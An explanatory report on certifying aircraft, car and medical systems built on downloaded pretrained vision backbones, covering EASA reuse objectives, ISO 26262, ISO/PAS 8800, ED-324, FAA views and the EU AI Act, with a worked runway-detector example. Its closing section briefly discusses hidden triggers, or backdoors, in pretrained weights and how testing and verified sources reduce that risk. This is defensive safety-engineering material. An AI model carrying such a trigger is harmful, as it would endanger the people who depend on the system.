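For cars, ISO 26262 allows a "proven in use" argument, in which a carmaker relies on a part's record in the field instead of some of the usual development evidence. The part and its use must be the same as before, or very similar. At the strictest level, ASIL D, the carmaker has to show with 70% confidence that the part causes fewer than one potentially dangerous incident per billion hours. If there have been no incidents at all, the record must cover

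$$t=\frac{-\ln(1-0.7)}{10^{-9}\text{ per hour}}\approx 1.2\times 10^{9}\text{ hours}$$

A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would need three years to build up this record. A large carmaker could do that if it never changed the detector. But most carmakers update their software more often than that, and the old detector's record doesn't automatically count for one with new weights.

Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a part as a "safety element out of context" before it knows which vehicle will use it. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and develops the part to meet the safety requirements that follow from them. The vehicle maker later checks whether the assumptions hold. For example, the supplier of a pedestrian detector might assume that the camera sits 1.3 metres above the road. If a truck maker mounts it at 2.5 metres, people look different in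 the image, and the supplier's test results no longer apply as they stand.

A downloaded backbone isn't a safety element of this kind, because its publisher usually developed it without following a safety standard or assuming a particular vehicle. A supplier could build a pedestrian detector on DINOv3 and offer the whole detector as a safety element, but the supplier would have to account for the backbone.

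### Where learned weights fit badly

The older rules assume that engineers can trace each piece of a program to a requirement. In 2025, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explained in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why engineers can't do this with neural networks. The three work for the helicopter makers Leonardo and Airbus and the avionics company Collins Aerospace. They point out that people can't interpret individual weights, so nobody can trace a requirement such as "find the runway from three miles away" to particular numbers in the file.

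Structural coverage, a standard measure of test quality, also fails for neural networks. It is the share of a program's code that the tests have run, so it can show, for example, that no test has reached the code for negative speeds. But every image passes through all the layers of a typical network, so Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The measure therefore can't show which situations the tests have left out.

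Other routes to reuse have similar problems. ISO 26262 lets a company qualify an existing software component by testing it against a written specification. This works for a sorting routine, but it is hard to write a specification for a backbone that produces features for later layers to use. An engineer can often reverse-engineer old code to work out what its author meant it to do, but can't recover the training images from a set of weights.

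*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also makes the general point that DO-178 and related standards are insufficient for AI-based systems, whose developers work from data rather than written requirements.

### Europe's objectives for reused models in aviation

The most detailed public rules on reusing networks are in Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. The paper isn't law, but EASA can use it to set the conditions for a particular project until formal rules exist.

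Its central idea is learning assurance, EASA's term for planned activities that give confidence in a trained model. EASA divides these activities into numbered objectives for managing data, training the model and installing it on the aircraft's computer. Chapter C.3.1.13 adds three objectives for reuse:

- Under RU-01, the applicant assesses the effects of reusing the model before building it in. The assessment covers the model's intended behaviour, its ODD, its performance, its documentation, its licence and the development level that the new use requires.
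- Under RU-02, the applicant analyses the model's functions to confirm that they suit the new system's requirements and architecture.
- Under RU-03, the applicant identifies functions that the new system won't use and prepares to deactivate them.

The amount of other work depends on whether the company installs the model unchanged or trains it further. EASA divides unchanged models into two categories and treats them differently. The company must convert a category 1 model before it can run on the aircraft's computer. A category 2 model comes ready to run, for instance as a software library, and already verified on a target computer.

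| Work | Model installed unchanged | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | for the test set only | for training and testing |
| Showing that the training was sound | credit from the supplier's documents, if they are good enough | all objectives apply |
| Verifying the trained model | required for category 1 only | all objectives apply |
| Converting it for the aircraft's computer | required for category 1 only | all objectives apply |
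| Verifying the installed model | required | required |

An applicant can take credit for objectives that the supplier's documents show have been met, but has to meet the rest itself. One of the objectives concerns quantified limits on how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data. An applicant who knows little about the training data will find it hard to calculate these limits, and the chapter doesn't explain how.

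A company has to do more work if it adapts a network to its own images than if it installs the network untouched, because fine-tuning creates new weights that no supplier has documented. This rule could encourage companies to buy finished models to save work, even though they would know less about those models than about ones they had trained themselves.

### A runway detector on a public backbone

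Suppose a company is developing a camera system that outlines the runway on the pilot's display during daylight approaches to 20 airports. It downloads a small DINOv3 transformer, adds a detection head, and fine-tunes both on its own labelled images. Meta has described how it chose the pretraining images, but it has not published the full collection. The company's RU-01 assessment might look like this:

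| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Does the intended behaviour match? | Only partly. The backbone produces general features, and finding runways is a new task. |
| Do the operating conditions match? | Unclear. Meta did not define an ODD, and Instagram pictures probably include few pilot's-eye views of a runway. |
| Is the performance good enough? | Unknown. Published scores for street scenes and everyday objects are weak evidence about runways. |
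| Is there enough documentation? | The training method is well described, but the records of individual images are missing. |
| Does the licence allow the use? | Probably, since it permits commercial use with some conditions. |
| Which development level applies? | That depends on what could happen if the outline is wrong. |

Whether the project can go ahead may depend on how much the pilots rely on the runway outline. If they can see the real runway and ignore a wrong outline, the worst effect might be a heavier workload and a smaller safety margin, which could allow DAL C. If they had to rely on the outline to land in fog, an error could cause a crash, and the function would need a stricter level, DAL A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will at first accept no learned components at those two levels.

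For RU-02, the company has to check whether the backbone's features are detailed enough. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from three nautical miles (5,556 metres) with a focal length of 2,400 pixels, is about 19 pixels wide in the image (2,400 × 45 / 5,556). The backbone cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the runway is little more than one patch wide. The company might enlarge the part of the image around the horizon, or add a small convolutional network for fine detail.

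RU-03 is easy to apply to whole output layers, which the company can delete, but much harder to apply to the backbone. Pretraining probably strengthened features that help with faces, food and pets. These features are spread across the same layers that the runway detector needs, so the company can't switch them off as it could an unused routine in ordinary software. At best, it can test whether they interfere with the detector.

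Since the company is fine-tuning the backbone, all the training objectives apply. Freezing the backbone and training only the head probably wouldn't change this, because EASA describes freezing the early layers as a normal part of transfer learning, its term for adapting a trained model to a new task. The company can do most of the required work for its own training run. It can keep a record of every image, repeat the run with different random seeds, and test the resulting models on approaches it set aside beforehand.

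The chapter isn't explicit about whether the data objectives also apply to the original pretraining. On a strict reading, the company would need records for about 1.7 billion images it has never seen. A lenient reading would treat the downloaded weights as only a starting point, like random numbers. But pretrained weights aren't neutral, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues' work suggests that they keep their influence where the new images don't vary, for example in weather the company never photographed. The company would be wise to agree on a reading with EASA before it begins.

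After approval, later changes bring back some of the work. EASA's chapter sets out which objectives apply to each kind of change, and for the runway detector the results would be roughly as follows:

| Change | New data | Training objectives | Installation objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a 21st airport | yes | most apply again | nearly all apply again |
| Finding helipads as well | yes | all apply again | all apply again |
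| Retraining with a newer version of PyTorch | no | all apply again | all apply again |
| Moving the same model to a new chip | no | only a final check for completeness | all apply again |

An approval can be narrow, as the row for the new airport shows. Even if the aircraft, camera and task stay the same, the company has to collect images of the new runway and show again that the model generalises and is robust.

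### What has changed since Issue 02

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where there may be nobody present to supervise.

According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the introduction, the proposal allows off-the-shelf models but strictly limits how critical their function may be and calls for careful evaluation of their performance. The summary also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather real-world data. The company could run its runway detector on real approaches with the display switched off and later compare the results with the aircraft's recorded position. That would help fill the gap left by missing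 pretraining records, at least for the conditions the aircraft met.

The objectives in Issue 02 still matter because EASA's plan for binding European rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, names Issue 02 as the starting point. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. As of September 2026, EASA was still moving towards such requirements, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

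### The draft industry standard and the installed model

Regulators usually leave the technical detail to industry standards. For machine learning in aviation, the standard will be ED-324, which the European body EUROCAE is writing with its US counterpart SAE, where it is called ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Guidance on how to use it is due in June 2027.

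The first edition will cover only supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, and models that stop learning before they enter service, according to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). For aircraft, it goes up to DAL C, which covers functions whose failure would have "minor" or "major" effects, but not "hazardous" or "catastrophic" ones. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B.

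It is unclear whether the standard's restriction to supervised learning covers pretraining. The runway company's fine-tuning is supervised, but DINOv3 was pretrained without labels. If the final text applies the restriction to both stages, an older ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet pictures would fit within the standard more easily than DINOv3.

Both EASA and the standards committee also require the installed model to behave like the trained one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, had already concluded that it is fundamental for a model's performance guarantees to hold after the move to the aircraft's computer. Conversion to low-precision numbers during that move can change the model's answers.

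Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, turn the requirement into an error budget. Let f(x) be the true position of a runway corner in image x, f₁(x) the trained model's answer, and f₂(x) the installed model's answer. Then

$$|f(x)-f_2(x)|\le|f(x)-f_1(x)|+|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|$$

Suppose the requirement allows an error of 10 pixels, and the trained model is never more than 7 pixels off on the test images. The installed model meets the requirement on those images as long as its answers differ from the trained model's by no more than 3 pixels. If the trained model were 10 pixels off, the installed model would have to match its answers exactly.

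To make the comparison possible, the draft standard requires a complete description of the trained model, including all its operations and how they fit together. Valot and colleagues distinguish several levels of detail, from the mathematics alone to the order of each addition and how the chip rounds. In their industrial examples, installed models could meet the original requirements even with lower-precision numbers. A company that shows this need not repeat all its earlier tests on the aircraft's computer. But an exact copy also reproduces any errors inherited from the backbone, so this evidence does not make up for missing pretraining records.

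### The US route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of systems that use it "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In its roadmap for AI safety, the FAA explains that this is because these systems gain their abilities by learning rather than through established engineering principles.

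EASA has begun by writing general guidance, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early project, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, which uses a compact neural network in place of a much heavier calculation. Collins chose this function partly because the risk is low. The pilot makes the decision, so the function needs only DAL D.

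Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would be enough and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", the FAA's usual tool for new technical questions. The FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

The FAA also has a complaint about ED-324. It thinks that the draft concentrates too much on how a company develops a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and to provide evidence that the installed system meets them:

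- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its results
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- how completely the development data cover the valid inputs

This approach might be easier for a company with a partly documented backbone, which could measure the first five on the finished runway detector without knowing where the weights came from. The last is harder because the FAA would have to decide whether good coverage in the company's own images is enough. A company that wants to sell in both markets may have to satisfy both authorities, and would then still have to answer EASA's questions about training.

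### Road vehicles

Car rules also apply to the vehicle and its functions. In the European Union an authority approves each type of vehicle, while in the United States the carmaker certifies that its cars meet the federal standards. Carmakers also use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which are not law, to show that they have worked carefully.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to learned components. As a "publicly available specification", it needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. It adds a development process for the AI part of a vehicle, from safety requirements to monitoring after the sale. Each dataset has its own life cycle, in which the developer specifies what it must contain, checks it and keeps it up to date. The developer also has to look for ways that errors in the data or training could lead to dangerous behaviour, and present the evidence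 in a structured argument.

This process suits a company that trains its own network better than one that downloads weights. A carmaker can require its own dataset to include 5,000 images of children at dusk, but it can't set requirements for pictures that another company collected years earlier. The most practical solution is to apply the full process to the fine-tuning data and the finished detector, and to treat the backbone as a possible source of errors by looking for its known weaknesses and testing for each one.

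More detailed rules from the same series don't seem close. In March 2026, ISO listed a proposed Part 2 of 8800 at stage 00.98, its code for an abandoned proposal. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a group that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a separate draft, ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI. The draft has an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools, which may help with the software that developers share.

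### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, has a category called SOUP, short for "software of unknown provenance". It covers generally available software not developed for medical use, and older software without adequate development records. A public backbone fits the first description and often the second.

A manufacturer may use software of unknown provenance (SOUP) if it identifies the exact version and states what the software must do and what it needs to run. If a failure could contribute to harm, the manufacturer must also check the supplier's published list of known bugs. These requirements work reasonably well for PyTorch, which has version numbers and public bug reports. Weights rarely come with anything similar. A bug list might include a crash on empty images in one version of a library, but no such list records that a backbone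 represents a rare kind of tumour poorly.

Medical device rules address missing records more openly than EASA's do. They allow for the possibility that the records may never be found, and require the manufacturer to explain how it will control the risk. The manufacturer must still show that the complete device is safe and works for its stated purpose, so classifying the backbone as software of unknown provenance (SOUP) doesn't replace any clinical evidence.

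The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products and the product needs an outside assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. In the Act's 2024 text, these requirements apply directly to products such as medical devices. For cars and aircraft, the EU has to build them into the existing sector rules, as EASA's proposals do for aviation.

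The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for safety components. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest, and the rules have changed since then. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), a post by a European research project, reports that new rules under the Act apply from 2 December 2026. Not every duty in the Act starts on that date, so manufacturers need to check the amended law for the date that applies to their type of product.

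The Act requires a company that sells a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information the maker needs. It exempts most components released under a free and open-source licence. So a maker of surgical cameras can demand records from a commercial supplier, but usually not from volunteers who put their network's weights online. The maker is responsible for the finished device in both cases.

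### Can tests replace missing training records?

Regulators don't fully agree on how much a model's history matters. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". In its complaint about ED-324, the FAA instead puts the finished product first. A company using a public backbone needs to know whether more rigorous testing can make up for missing pretraining records.

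The best argument for testing is that the installed network is a fixed set of calculations. Pretraining can affect an aircraft only through the network's weights, which engineers can test as often as they like. Good records don't make a network safe. Even if Meta released all 1.7 billion images, a person viewing one per second nonstop would need 54 years to see them all. The company building the runway detector could learn more about it from a few hundred real approaches in haze than from a list of Instagram pictures.

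Tests, however, reveal only the problems that someone thought to look for. When Salman and colleagues laid a chain-link pattern over test pictures, they already knew that ImageNet had a class for chain-link fences. Few people would try such a test without that knowledge. Records help engineers guess where a network might fail, and can also help expose a hidden trigger.

Missing pretraining records can make test results misleading. If the backbone was pretrained on photographs of the test airports, the detector may do better on those images than on new ones. Even without records, the company can avoid this by testing only on pictures taken after the publisher released the weights, since pretraining can't have included them. Comparing the detector with a version trained from scratch can also reveal a weakness inherited from the backbone, even if the company never learns which images caused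 it.

EASA accepts reconstructed evidence in one case, when a company needs a stricter development level for a model it developed earlier. The company may then use reverse engineering to produce missing records. It could retest the old model or write a better description of it, but it can't reconstruct the list of pretraining images. EASA's chapter doesn't extend this permission to public backbones in general.

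The case for testing seems stronger when a function's errors have limited consequences. If pilots can check a runway outline against the view from the cockpit, an occasional error is tolerable, and testing on new images from the real aircraft addresses most of the doubts about the backbone. A hidden trigger remains possible, but a company can reduce that risk by getting the weights directly from a trusted publisher and confirming that nobody has altered the file.

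Testing alone can't show that a network is reliable enough for the most critical functions. Guidance for large aircraft allows a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate by testing would take around three billion hours without a failure. EASA's initial refusal to accept learned components at DAL A or B applies even to a network whose developer has documented every training image.
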